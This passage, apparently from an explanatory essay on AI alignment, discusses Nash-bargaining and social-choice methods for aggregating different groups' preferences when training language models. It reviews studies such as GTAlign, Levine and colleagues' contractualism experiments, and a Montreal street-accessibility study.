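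The method needs only one comparison from each user. The number of users needed grows slowly with the number of groups but is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest one, so a group of 0.1 per cent requires about a hundred times as many users as a group of 10 per cent. In tests on people's ratings of coffee and on ratings generated by language models, the method reduced distortion in every group compared with Nash learning and other methods that ignore groups. The worst-off group improved substantially without making the others worse off, which is easier to achieve when groups don't have to share an answer.

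*GTAlign* (2025) uses a product like the weighted Nash solution, but for two parties, the user and the language model itself. Across its tasks, the product led to higher combined welfare than the user's welfare alone, the model's welfare alone or a weighted sum of the two. The average improvement was 7.2 per cent. This is evidence that a product can work as a training objective, though the designers defined both parties' welfare, and the model isn't a person or group with a claim of its own.

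### Where training differs from a network

None of these experiments tests how the rules behave in a very large population. Chakraborty and colleagues used two simulated groups in each test, and *GTAlign* had two parties. Zhong and colleagues' simulations with a Nash objective had 24 parties in three clusters. A million comparisons sorted into two groups would still test only a two-party problem.

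Training a language model differs from running a communication network in ways that adding more groups would not change. A network measures each user's rate, while a developer has to infer people's utilities from their choices, which are noisy and may be strategic. Without an agreement, every network user has a rate of zero, but nobody has settled what the fallback should be for a language model. Suppose 80 per cent of people want answer A, 20 per cent want B, and each person gains 1 from the preferred answer and 0 from the other. If the fallback is no answer, the Nash solution gives A 80 per cent of the time. If the fallback is an existing model that always gives A, any change would make the majority worse off, so the solution is to keep giving only A.

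The penalty for moving away from the original model limits how much the model's answers change overall, but a permitted change can still leave one group worse off than before.

A base station can give one phone more data by taking a little transmission time from each of the others, but training a shared language model to answer one group's questions differently may change its answers to everyone. Training by group can reduce this problem for questions such as which coffee to recommend, but not for a limit on orders of synthetic DNA, because the same limit has to protect people in every group.

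The mathematics may be less of an obstacle. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes models by their effects instead of their internal parameters. If utilities depend linearly on these effects, maximising total utility means maximising a linear function over a convex set. A sum of logarithms would also be concave on that set, as it is in networks. The paper illustrates the approach with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, language-model answers and trolley problems. This approach makes the objective easier to optimise once the utilities are known, but somebody still has to choose the fallback.

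### Models that simulate a bargain

Each time it faces a decision, a language model could also work out what the parties would agree to. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that the ideal agreement maximises the Nash product. Finding that agreement often takes too many resources, so they want models to use simple rules in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation when a case is unusual or the stakes are high.

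They tested this on four models, changing only the instructions. The test used 240 short cases that an AI agent might face, and they had developed the instructions on another 130. In one case, the agent has to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator who can't be reached. Half of the 240 cases were easy because the usual rule gave the right answer. In the rest, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protects.

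Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a bargain were nearly always right on both, but wrote the longest answers. Models allowed to choose a method mostly used rules for easy cases and bargaining for hard ones, with results in between. The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from being able to choose.

Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and decided the correct answers themselves, based on the agreement a simulated bargain should reach. The experiment therefore shows that models can follow this kind of reasoning, but not that real people would accept the result. Each case also involves only a few characters, and in the hard cases they all benefit, whereas a population has to deal with conflicts where some people lose whatever it decides.

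The formula for choosing a method would need to change for large groups. It subtracts a penalty for computation from the expected Nash product, which can grow or shrink exponentially with the number of parties. If each party gains 2, the product is 1,024 for ten parties and about 10³⁰ for a hundred, so almost any amount of computation seems worthwhile. If each gains 0.5, the product for a hundred parties is about 10⁻³⁰, and no computation seems worthwhile. Changing the unit of utility can turn one case into the other without changing the Nash solution. Using the geometric mean would remove the exponential dependence, but someone would still have to decide how much computation a given increase in the mean justifies.

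Levine and colleagues also describe shortcuts that avoid simulating every party. A model can estimate what would happen if everyone followed a proposed rule, or reuse weights that people have already negotiated for one another's welfare. Separate models could also represent different stakeholders in a debate, and a human committee could accept or reject the outcome. These methods make the calculation manageable, but a simulated negotiation can only include interests that the model has information about.

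In *Negotiative Alignment*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) showed how easily such interests can be overlooked. They studied 35 residents of Montreal, 12 of whom rated pictures of 20 streets. Some LGBTQIA2+ participants gave one street the top accessibility score of 4, while wheelchair users gave it the lowest, 1. Group discussions resolved some disagreements about facts, such as whether a street had ramps, but other disagreements remained because people had different needs. Mushkani and colleagues propose a system that keeps these disagreements visible and adjusts each group's weight as negotiations continue. Changing the weights would also change the bargaining problem, so participants would have to agree on who controls the weights.
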